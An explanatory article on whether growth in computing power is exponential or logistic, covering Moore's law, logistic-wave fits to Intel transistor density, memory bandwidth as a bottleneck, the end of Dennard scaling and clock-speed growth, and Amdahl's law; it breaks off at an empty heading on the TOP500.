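# Exponential or Logistic Growth in Computing Power, and the Shift of the Bottleneck from Processing to Memory

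## Growth curves and the parts of a computer

Computing power is the amount of calculation that a computer, or all computers together, can do in a given time. Since the 1960s it has grown exponentially, increasing by about the same factor in each period of equal length. Nothing physical can grow this way forever, because the atoms in a chip, the electricity to run it and the money to buy it are all finite. Some industry observers now claim that the growth is becoming logistic, following an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and flattens towards a fixed level. Another claim is that the main limit on what computers can do has moved from arithmetic to memory, the parts that store data and deliver them to the processor. Judging either claim requires a little mathematics and a basic understanding of a computer's parts.

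### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it obeys the equation

y′ = ky

In the equation y′ = ky, y is the quantity itself, such as the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip. The symbol y′ is how fast y is rising at a given moment, here in transistors per year, and k is a constant called the growth rate. Because y′ is proportional to y, doubling the number of transistors also doubles the number added per year. The solution is y = Ce^(kt), where t is time, C is the value of y at t = 0 and e is about 2.718.

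A quantity that grows exponentially at a rate k has a fixed doubling time of 0.693/k, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If k is 0.35 per year, the quantity doubles about every two years, whether it is growing from one thousand to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. A quantity that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year doubles about every nine months.

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve stays near the bottom for most of its length and then rises steeply, so it is hard to see whether the growth has been steady. Analysts therefore plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth is a straight line on that scale, as Our World in Data points out in *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), and growth that slows down bends towards the horizontal.

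The logistic law adds one factor:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

L is the saturation level, where the curve flattens. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call the factor in brackets the damping term. While y is tiny compared with L, this term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, the term falls towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. The relative growth rate is k(1 − y/L), which is 99% of its starting value when y is 1% of L, 90% when y is 10% of L and 50% when y is half of L.

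The table compares a logistic curve that starts at 1% of L, with an initial doubling time of two years, to an exponential curve that starts from the same point.

| Years elapsed | Logistic curve (share of L) | Its growth rate (share of k) | Exponential curve (share of L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 6.9 | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 13.3 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 19.6 | 90% | 10% | 891% |

After seven years the two curves stand at 10% and 11% of L. On a logarithmic axis where one centimetre represents a factor of ten, they lie 0.4 millimetres apart, and the ordinary scatter of real measurements would hide the gap. After thirteen years the gap is only three millimetres, although the growth rate has already halved. Early measurements therefore provide very little information about L, a difficulty that Sandberg and colleagues discuss at length.

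The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it reaches half of L, so yearly additions are largest there. If a manufacturer's cumulative sales followed a logistic curve, its best year would come when the percentage growth of the total had fallen to half its starting rate.

### Moore's law

The best-known exponential in computing comes from Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. His *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) explains that putting more components (transistors, resistors and the like) on one chip made each of them cheaper, until defects spoiled so many of the larger chips that the cost per component rose again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. It had been rising by "roughly a factor of two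 per year", and he saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. The evidence was thin, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five data points behind the line, from 1959 to 1964.

The forecast held, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called device and circuit cleverness, largely designs that used less of the chip's surface for wiring and gaps between components.

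Moore expected chips to keep getting larger, and lines finer, at the old pace. But he thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most, since the densest memory design of the day already packed its elements nearly as tightly as was practical. He therefore forecast that the overall rate would slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

One part of the growth was saturating, while the total kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling about every 1.7 years (640-fold in sixteen years), close to Moore's new figure. Moore could foresee the slowdown because he knew how much of a chip's surface was still wasted. It was not visible in the curve of total components, which had followed the yearly doubling up to 1975.

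The engineer Carver Mead named the trend Moore's law, and the name now usually refers to the number of transistors per chip doubling every two years. It is an observation about an industry, not a law of nature. Our World in Data finds that the number has doubled at about this rate for more than half a century.

### Four meanings of "computing power"

Moore counted components on a chip. People also use the term "Moore's law" for improvements in the speed, price and amount of computing, but each of these changes at its own rate.

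Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. It differs from the number per chip, because a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger, as Moore's factor of 20 shows. (Our World in Data uses the word density for the count per chip, a common habit.)

A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers it can do per second. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Their speed has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Part of that gain came from using less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the bits in each number doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little left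 to gain from shrinking them further.

A 2026 analysis by Epoch AI compares operations per dollar for the GB300, a recent chip from the American company Nvidia, and Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and does about 200 times the work, so it performs some 37 times as many operations per dollar. Across chip generations, operations per dollar have doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If each chip is weighted by what buyers spent on it, the doubling time since 2023 is 1.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3. The weighted average of operations per dollar rises in jumps, as buyers switch to a new generation. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled within a year.

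The total power of installed chips depends on their number and speed. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. It measures their combined power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the rest of the growth, roughly 1.7-fold a year, must come from buyers spending more.

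These quantities influence one another, but their growth need not slow at the same time. If density stopped improving, the installed total could still grow as long as customers kept buying more chips. Anyone who claims that computing power is levelling off therefore needs to specify which of the four they mean.

All these figures are also based on theoretical maximum speeds from specification sheets. Epoch AI cautions that real performance can fall well short of these maximums, and lists memory bandwidth among the reasons.

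### Processors and their memory

To add two numbers, a processor fetches both from memory, adds them in an arithmetic unit and writes the result back. FLOP/s measures only the speed of the addition.

The numbers are stored in two main kinds of memory. SRAM (static random-access memory) is on the processor chip itself and uses six transistors for each bit. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is on separate chips and stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, accessed through a single transistor. A DRAM cell therefore takes up far less space and costs much less than an SRAM cell. However, its charge leaks away, so the circuit has to refresh every cell repeatedly. Carnegie Mellon lecture slides contrast this complication with the simplicity of the DRAM cell.

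Large memories are also slow. According to lecture notes from ShanghaiTech University, an SRAM of 512 bytes responds in less than a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), while a DRAM of several gigabytes takes about 50 nanoseconds. Computers therefore keep copies of the data in current use in small SRAM stores and leave everything else in DRAM. The purpose, according to an MIT (2023) lecture, is to "fake a large, fast, cheap memory". This works well when a program returns to the same data many times, and badly when it needs each item only once.

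SRAM alone is too small for the largest programs. Cerebras and Groq built chips filled with SRAM to avoid DRAM, but language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, soon outgrew those chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

Most AI chips rely instead on high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack up to 16 DRAM chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon and place the stack beside the processor. Memory capacity is how many bytes a memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and processor per second. HBM still stores data in DRAM cells, but these connections give it higher bandwidth.

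Ma and Patterson give round figures for a stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, and for a standard DDR5 memory module. The module holds 64 gigabytes and the stack only 48, but the stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, compared with 51 for the module. A processor could read the full stack in about 0.03 seconds but would need 1.25 seconds to read the module. Each data wire carries 6.4 billion bits per second in both cases, and the stack is faster because it has 2,048 wires while the module has 64. Connecting that many wires to the stack is practical only over a very short distance.

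Fetching data from farther away also takes more energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from DRAM outside the processor chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures are for an older generation of chips and are best read as orders of magnitude. Patel and Singh argue that progress in processors has not closed the gap.

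### Why the slowest step sets the speed

A bottleneck is the step that determines how fast a whole process runs, so speeding up any other step gains little or nothing. *All About Rooflines*, from the 2025 guide *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers then at Google DeepMind, estimates a job's running time from two durations. The arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and the data transfer time is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A chip can usually fetch the next numbers while it works on the previous ones, so the job takes about as long as the longer of the two. If the chip could not overlap them, the job would take at most twice that.

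An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its HBM. Multiplying two lists of a billion such numbers item by item and adding up the products takes 2 billion operations and 4 billion bytes of data. The arithmetic would take 2 microseconds (millionths of a second) and loading the data about 1,200, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would halve the total time, but doubling the number of arithmetic units would not reduce it.

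Multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in AI, can be limited by the processor instead of memory, because the processor can use each number many times after loading it once. Which one is the limit depends on the number of operations per byte of data. In Patel and Singh's formula, the achievable speed is the lesser of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations per byte. For the H100, the two are equal at about 300 operations per byte. The job with the two lists does half an operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it.

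Memory capacity also limits performance. If the data do not fit in the memory beside the processor, either some of the data have to come over slower links, or several chips have to share the job and spend time exchanging results.

Whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck depends on the work as well as the machine, though an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture treats the link to main memory as the limit on most modern computers and calls it the "memory bottleneck". The H100's threshold of 300 is its arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth. New generations of chips have usually raised arithmetic speed more than bandwidth. This raises the threshold, and work that used to keep the arithmetic units busy begins to leave them waiting for data. Engineers call this state the memory wall.

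## Transistor density on Intel chips, 1959 to 2013

Moore's count of components per chip rose partly because chips grew larger. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) removed the effect of chip size by studying transistors per unit area. They conclude that density rose in S-shaped waves rather than exponentially. They estimate that the latest wave would saturate at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre and was close to that level by 2013.

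### The densest chip of each year

The data give the number of transistors and the area of each chip for Fairchild's early integrated circuits and Intel's processors. Burg and Ausubel kept only the densest product for each year, because manufacturers go on selling chips from older production lines, and including these would have obscured the highest density the industry could achieve. They chose Fairchild and Intel because these companies offer the longest public series and because Moore worked at both. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas the following year.

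The fitted number of transistors per chip follows Moore's law, doubling every 14 months until the early 1970s and every 25 months after that. Chip area also grew exponentially, doubling every 8.3 years. Density is the number of transistors divided by the area, so its growth rate is the transistor count's growth rate minus the area's. In the later period, the count doubled 0.48 times a year and the area 0.12 times, so density doubled 0.36 times a year, or once every 33 months. A direct fit to density gives the same figure. Bigger chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth in transistor counts after the early 1970s.

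### One exponential, two waves or six

The simplest model they tried is a stepwise exponential, which has one constant growth rate up to the early 1970s and a lower one afterwards. The alternative is a sum of logistic curves:

T(t) = Σ Lᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Here T is density in year t, and each term of the sum is one wave of growth. Lᵢ is the wave's saturation level, τᵢ is its midpoint (the year it reaches half of Lᵢ), and rᵢ is its growth rate, written k in the logistic law. When one wave flattens, total density can still rise because a later and larger wave is under way.

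Burg and Ausubel describe the length of a wave by its characteristic time, the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its saturation level. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the share already reached to the share still to come grows exponentially at the rate r. This ratio is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so it grows 81-fold over the characteristic time, which is therefore ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r. A wave with a characteristic time of 9.5 years has r = 0.46 per year and an early doubling time of 1.5 years.

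| Model | Fitted values | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise exponential | Doubling every 17 months from 1959, every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | Midpoints 1979 and 2008, characteristic time 9.5 years each | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | Midpoints 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, characteristic times 4.9 to 9.5 years | −46 |

AICc is the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing models of different complexity. A model with more adjustable numbers will nearly always follow the data more closely, so the score has to charge for them:

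AICc = 2p − 2 ln(ℓ) + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

In this formula, p is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points and ℓ is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the model. A lower score is better, and only differences between scores matter. By the usual conversion, a model that scores Δ points worse than another is e^(−Δ/2) times as well supported. The 14-point gap between the exponential and the two-wave model favours the two waves by a factor of about 1,100. The 6-point gap between the two-wave and six-wave models corresponds to a factor of about 20.

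The exponential also predicted too little density for every chip since 1999, all of which lay well above the fitted line. Its errors in neighbouring years were similar, whereas a good model leaves errors that look random.

### How far to trust the waves

Each wave is logistic in density itself, but Burg and Ausubel fitted the curves on the logarithm of density. On an ordinary scale, the last decade would have dominated the fit, because a 10% error in 2013 is about 900,000 transistors per square millimetre, several times the density of any chip made before 2000. Fitting the logarithm gives a 10% error the same weight in every year. The drawback is that the few most recent points, which determine the final saturation level, count no more than the points from the early 1960s.

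On a logarithmic scale, the sum of the waves looks like a staircase because each saturation level is roughly ten times the one before. Chip makers introduce new manufacturing processes every few years, so the highest density each year will rise and pause whatever the long-run trend. A model built from steps will therefore fit the data better than a straight line does. The better fit is evidence of uneven growth, but much weaker evidence that any of the waves was approaching a physical limit.

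Burg and Ausubel chose the number of waves from the data instead of predicting it in advance. They ran a program that searched for fast growth followed by several nearly flat years, and used the results as the starting point for the six-wave fit. The fit then adjusted three parameters per wave to the same data, for a total of 18 parameters and at most 55 yearly points. AICc includes a penalty for the 18 parameters but not for the search that settled on six waves and roughly placed them. Burg and Ausubel argue that reading the midpoints and durations directly from the data minimizes overfitting (matching the accidents of one data set). This would be more convincing if the values had come from other data. For example, they could have fitted the waves to chips up to 1995 and compared the result with later chips.

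This objection applies less to the two-wave model, which has only 6 parameters and already accounts for 14 of the 20 points by which the six-wave model beats the exponential. It also fits well within the period. For 1999 it gives about 156,000 transistors per square millimetre, and a laptop version of Intel's Pentium II from that year had 152,000.

The waves correspond only loosely to inventions. Burg and Ausubel link the first wave to Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959; the second to the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor, which became standard in nearly all later chips; the fifth to Intel's 80486 processor of 1989; and the sixth to deep-ultraviolet laser lithography, which prints finer patterns on silicon. But the 80486 is a product, not a manufacturing technique, and the fitted midpoint of the fifth wave is 1999. Burg and Ausubel hedge several of these links with "perhaps" and write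 that such models describe growth without trying to explain its causes.

Two of the paper's saturation levels, given as base-ten logarithms, cannot be right as printed because they fall well outside their own confidence intervals. The first wave of the two-wave fit has a level of 3.0 and an interval of 3.45 to 3.50. The last wave of the six-wave fit has a level of 9.95, or about nine billion transistors per square millimetre, and an interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The intended values are probably about 3.45 and 6.95, which match the corresponding waves in the other fit. A third level, 5.83, is just outside its interval of 5.7 to 5.8, but that could be rounding. These errors do not change the paper's argument.

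In both wave models, the final wave has its midpoint in 2008 and levels off near 10 million transistors per square millimetre. In the two-wave fit, the interval for this level is only 9.1 to 10.7 million. The wave had completed 91% of its growth by 2013, so the usual problem that early data cannot determine a saturation level hardly applies.

### Density since 2013

Apple (2020) announced the M1, its first processor designed for Mac computers, in November 2020 and reported that it had 16 billion transistors. *M1*, an entry in the online chip reference WikiChip, lists its area as 119 square millimetres, and Tom's Hardware's *Apple M1 vs Apple M14 Floorplans* gives about 120.5. These areas imply a density of 133 to 135 million transistors per square millimetre, 13 times the fitted saturation level. Burg and Ausubel published nine months after the M1 went on sale.

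| Year | Chip | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Density (millions per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Apple A7, phone | 1.0 | 102 | 10 |
| 2015 | Intel Broadwell-U, laptop | 1.9 | 133 | 14 |
| 2017 | Apple A11, phone | 4.3 | 89 | 48 |
| 2020 | Apple A14, phone | 11.8 | 88 | 134 |
| 2020 | Apple M1, laptop | 16 | 119 | 134 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100, AI | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| 2023 | Apple A17, phone | 19 | 104 | 183 |
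| 2025 | Nvidia GB202, graphics | 92.2 | 750 | 123 |

Intel itself passed the level in 2015. Densities of different kinds of chip are not strictly comparable, because memory cells, arithmetic circuits and the parts that handle outside signals hold transistors at different densities. But even the least dense chip in the table since 2017 is almost five times as dense as the model allows.

Part of the explanation is the choice of company. *How long has the semiconductor industry got?*, a trade-press article in eeNews Europe, objects that the analysis relies on Intel's roadmap, which had stalled while the contract manufacturers TSMC and Samsung pressed on. Intel's progress had slowed badly, and its server processors of 2023 held only about 30 million transistors per square millimetre. Burg and Ausubel had only unofficial estimates of Intel's figures after 2013, and they thought these seemed to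 support their model. They were partly right about Intel, since its progress did slow, but their limit of 10 million was too low for Intel and wrong as a limit on what manufacturers in general can build.

Burg and Ausubel did leave room for more growth. In what they call "a speculative leap", they fitted another logistic curve through the midpoints of their six waves. On this curve the succession of waves itself saturates after "one or possibly two more pulses". At about tenfold per wave, one more would end near 100 million transistors per square millimetre and two near a billion. Density on Apple's phone chips rose 14-fold from 2013 to 2020, which looks a good deal like a seventh wave. But Burg and Ausubel describe the next wave as "due", when density on the most advanced chips on the market had already risen more than tenfold. Their guess about who would pay for the next advances, which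 named artificial intelligence as a strong possibility, has held up better. Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, quotes TSMC's chief executive attributing the company's expected expansion in 2026 to smartphones and AI.

Growth has slowed sharply since 2020. Density in Apple's phone chips doubled about every 22 months from the A7 to the A14, faster than on Intel's chips in the decades before. From the A14 to the A17 it rose by 37% in three years, a doubling time of nearly seven years. In September 2026 Apple announced the A20 Pro, a phone processor made on a 2-nanometre process. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* explains that "2 nm" is the name of a process generation and does not measure any part of a transistor. According to Jacobs, TSMC's 2-nanometre process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area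 than its predecessor on mixed designs, and up to 20% more on pure logic. Mixed designs gain less partly because their SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. A 15% gain on the A17 would bring density to about 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

Growth in transistor counts has held up better than growth in density, as it did in Burg and Ausubel's data. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found the number per chip still rising exponentially, with processors on their pre-2014 trend. It also found that shrinking transistors could not by itself keep pace with Moore's law, and that the largest graphics chips were growing in area. Manufacturers have since increased the total area further by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's 2026 AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors spread over four pieces, a total that does not reveal the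 slowdown in density.

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, proposes a curve in which transistor density keeps growing without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. His formula sets the logarithm of density equal to a·x/ln(x) + b, where x is the number of years since 1943 and a and b are constants. Zhang shows the fit on charts but gives no score to compare with Burg and Ausubel's AICc.

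Zhang's curve also seems to bend too little. The slope of x/ln(x) in 2022 is 81% of its slope in 1965, which implies that the doubling time lengthened by only about a quarter. In Zhang's own summary, the doubling time rose from one year, in Moore's first forecast, to more than three. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that the strong evidence of slowing is not evidence of a saturation level. Zhang cautiously bets that the formula will hold for another twenty years.

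### Successive S-curves and the long exponential

Growth can remain exponential even as each wave flattens, if another wave always follows. Burg and Ausubel trace the idea of linked S-curves to Richard Foster and Clayton Christensen, who wrote in 1985 and 1992 about how one technology replaces another. A technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, by which time a successor has begun to improve. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized this argument about computing. He counted five successive technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits) and argued that the amount of calculation a dollar buys had grown exponentially, or faster, through all of them. On this view, the end of Moore's law would be only the end of the fifth technology.

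The six waves show how the arithmetic works. The table uses the published logarithms, with the last corrected to 6.95.

| Midpoint of wave | Years since previous midpoint | Saturation level (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | | 18 | |
| 1972 | 6 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 8 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 11 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 8 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9 | 8.9 million | 13 |

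The saturation levels would lie on an exponential if each wave multiplied the level by the same factor and the waves came at equal intervals. Intel's levels fit an exponential only roughly, because the factor varies between 8 and 22 and the interval between 6 and 11 years. The level rose about 490,000-fold in 42 years, doubling every 27 months on average. Although every wave saturated, long-run growth was close to Moore's 1975 forecast.

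Forecasters have repeatedly been wrong when they took the flattening of one technology for the end of progress, and the M1 is a recent example. A slowdown in the old technology helps produce this pattern because it raises the reward for finding a new one, and a chip maker that finds it first gains customers from its rivals. Zhang quotes Moore's 2003 remark: "No exponential is forever: but 'forever' can be delayed!"

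Exponential growth lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving at the same pace as past ones and with gains of the same size, and nothing guarantees that they will. Intel acknowledges this when it calls Moore's law a projection that "relies on innovation and technological advancement for its continued truth". The latest new technology, a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides, arrived on schedule, but it raised density at TSMC by 15% to 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* lists a planned 1.3-fold increase between Intel's 2025 process and the next, due around 2028, which would mean a doubling every eight years.

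Burg and Ausubel also note that every new pulse needs exponentially growing investment in research, and they suspect that economic limits may matter at least as much as physical ones. Tom's Hardware counts only three companies in the world that can still make the most advanced chips. Kurzweil's supporters can fairly reply that his measure is calculation per dollar, which can keep rising through better designs and larger packages after density has stalled, but they then give up the claim about density.

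The argument is also hard to refute, because its defenders can read any flat stretch as the pause before the next wave. Burg and Ausubel's curves are likewise limited as forecasts, since in 2013 they could indicate that Intel's current wave was nearly over, but not when or at which company the next would begin. A new wave has not always followed. Processor clock speed rose exponentially for decades until the mid-2000s, and no new technology has since restored that growth.

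## Processor clock speed, which stopped rising in the mid-2000s

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, timed by an electrical signal called the clock. A higher clock speed makes a program run faster without any change to the program, provided its data arrive in time. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz, or 740,000 steps per second, according to *CPU DB*, a study of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues.

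| Year | Intel processor | Clock speed (megahertz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 |
| 1978 | 8086 | 5 |
| 1985 | 80386 | 16 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1,500 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3,800 |
| 2008 | Core i7 | 3,200 |
| 2023 | Core i9 | 3,200 (6,000 in short bursts) |

From 1971 to 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest chips doubled every 32 months on average. At that pace, it would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2026. According to The Next Platform (2019), processors in 2019 rarely ran much above 3.5 gigahertz, and 5 gigahertz was close to the maximum. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the processors in that year's fastest supercomputer at 1.55 gigahertz.

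### Dennard scaling

The rise depended on a relationship that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974, in a paper that the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. They worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. The power that a transistor uses in switching is

P = αCV²f

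Here C is the transistor's capacitance, the charge it takes on per volt. V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches, typically about a tenth.

If every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4, roughly one generation of manufacturing, the transistor's area halves. Its insulating layer also becomes 1.4 times thinner, so its capacitance falls only by a factor of 1.4. If the voltage falls by the same factor, switching the transistor takes half as much charge. The current falls only by a factor of 1.4, so the transistor switches 1.4 times faster and the clock can speed up to match. The second column of the table shows the result, and the third shows what happens if the voltage cannot fall.

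| Quantity after one generation | Voltage falls 1.4-fold | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

As long as the voltage fell, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, ran them 1.4 times faster, and produced the same heat per unit of area.

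Chip makers never followed this recipe exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, and Danowitz and colleagues find that it then fell only with roughly the square root of transistor size. Designers also raised the clock speed faster than transistors improved, by cutting each instruction into more and shorter steps. Intel's 80386 had two steps and a late Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz without this technique. Because of both departures from the recipe, power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005.

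### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a small current still leaks through, and it grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor leaks ten times more for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops, so lowering it from 300 to 180 millivolts multiplies the leakage by at least 100. The 60-millivolt figure depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, which varies with temperature and does not fall as transistors shrink.

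Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the transistor would then switch more slowly, because its speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that total power for a given speed is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Chip makers have kept the threshold at about the level that gives this ratio, so the supply voltage has fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s.

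The insulating layer under the gate also reached a limit. It leaks significantly when less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). New insulating materials eased that problem from 2007, but the voltage has fallen only from about 1 volt in the mid-2000s to about 0.7 today.

Heat then limited clock speed. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises much faster than speed. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, a 20% faster clock uses 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the power.

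### What forecasters expected

In 1989 Intel engineers extrapolated twenty years of data and predicted a clock speed of over 250 megahertz for 2000. The Pentium 4 released in 2000 ran six times faster. In February 2001 Intel's architecture chief, Pat Gelsinger, wrote in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that he expected the processor of 2010 to have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Intel's top desktop chip of 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors but ran at 3.3 gigahertz. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* lists another Intel forecast, 10 gigahertz by 2005 on less than one volt.

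The forecast failed for a reason given in the same Gelsinger paper, which projects the power of future chips from existing trends and finds it "prohibitively large for any practical application". The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported the warning that chips on the current path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade.

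Gelsinger had some reason to expect a solution, because clock speeds had flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, and had risen again when the industry moved to CMOS, the type of circuit it still uses. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. Clock speeds rose 50-fold in the 1990s, about 13-fold from better manufacturing and 4-fold from design.

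The slowdown could have been predicted from physics, since Dennard himself had noted in 1974 that not every voltage could shrink, but not from the clock-speed data, in which growth was fastest just before it ended. Some later charts made the slowdown even harder to see. In Ray Kurzweil's plot *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the points for 2001 to 2016 are projections from a 2002 industry roadmap, according to the source note.

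### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stopped rising, and chip makers used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Gelsinger had recommended this in 2001, citing Pollack's rule, which holds that the speed of a single core grows only with the square root of its area. Doubling the area of one core makes it about 1.4 times faster, while two cores can do nearly twice the work if the job can be split well between them.

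Two cores at half the clock speed can also match one core at full speed while using less power. If the slower clock allows a voltage 30% lower, each core uses about a quarter of the original power (0.5 × 0.7²), and the pair uses about half.

The catch is that many jobs do not divide fully. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence in 1967. If a share p of a job can be spread over n cores and the rest must run in sequence, the speed-up over one core is

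S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A job might need 100 minutes on one core, 95 of which can be divided among cores. On 16 cores it takes 5 + 95/16, or 10.9 minutes, a speed-up of 9.1. On 1,000 cores it takes 5.1 minutes, a speed-up of 19.6, and no number of cores can bring it below 5 minutes. A faster clock shortens both the divisible and indivisible parts. Starting from 16 cores, doubling the clock speed would cut the time to 5.5 minutes, while doubling the number of cores would cut it only to 8 minutes.

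Amdahl's formula is a logistic curve in disguise. If the number of cores grows exponentially, so that n = e^(kt), the speed-up becomes

S = L / (1 + p/(1 − p) · e^(−kt)), with L = 1/(1 − p)

For the 100-minute job, the saturation level L is 20, and the inflection point comes at 19 cores, where the speed-up is 10. Exponential growth in the number of cores gives only logistic growth in the speed of a fixed job. Unlike with most logistic curves, the saturation level is easy to find in advance, by timing the part of the job that cannot be divided.

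However, John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, argued in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually run larger problems in the same time, such as a simulation with a finer grid, instead of running the same job faster. If the divisible part of the example grows 1,000-fold and runs on 1,000 cores, the job still takes 100 minutes and the machine does about 950 times the work. Amdahl's limit is therefore severe for a word processor but much milder for simulations and AI.

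*High-Performance Statistical Computing (HPSC)* (Abdulah, Salvaña and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from multicore processors to more specialised chips, first graphics chips, which Nvidia originally designed for games, and then chips built for AI, such as Google's TPU. These chips save transistors and energy because many arithmetic units share the same control circuits, but they suit fewer kinds of work. Nvidia's H100 has a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, slower than a Pentium 4 from 2004. It does about 540,000 operations on 16-bit numbers in each clock step, while the Intel 4004 needed about 12 steps for one instruction.

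### The TOP500 after 2013

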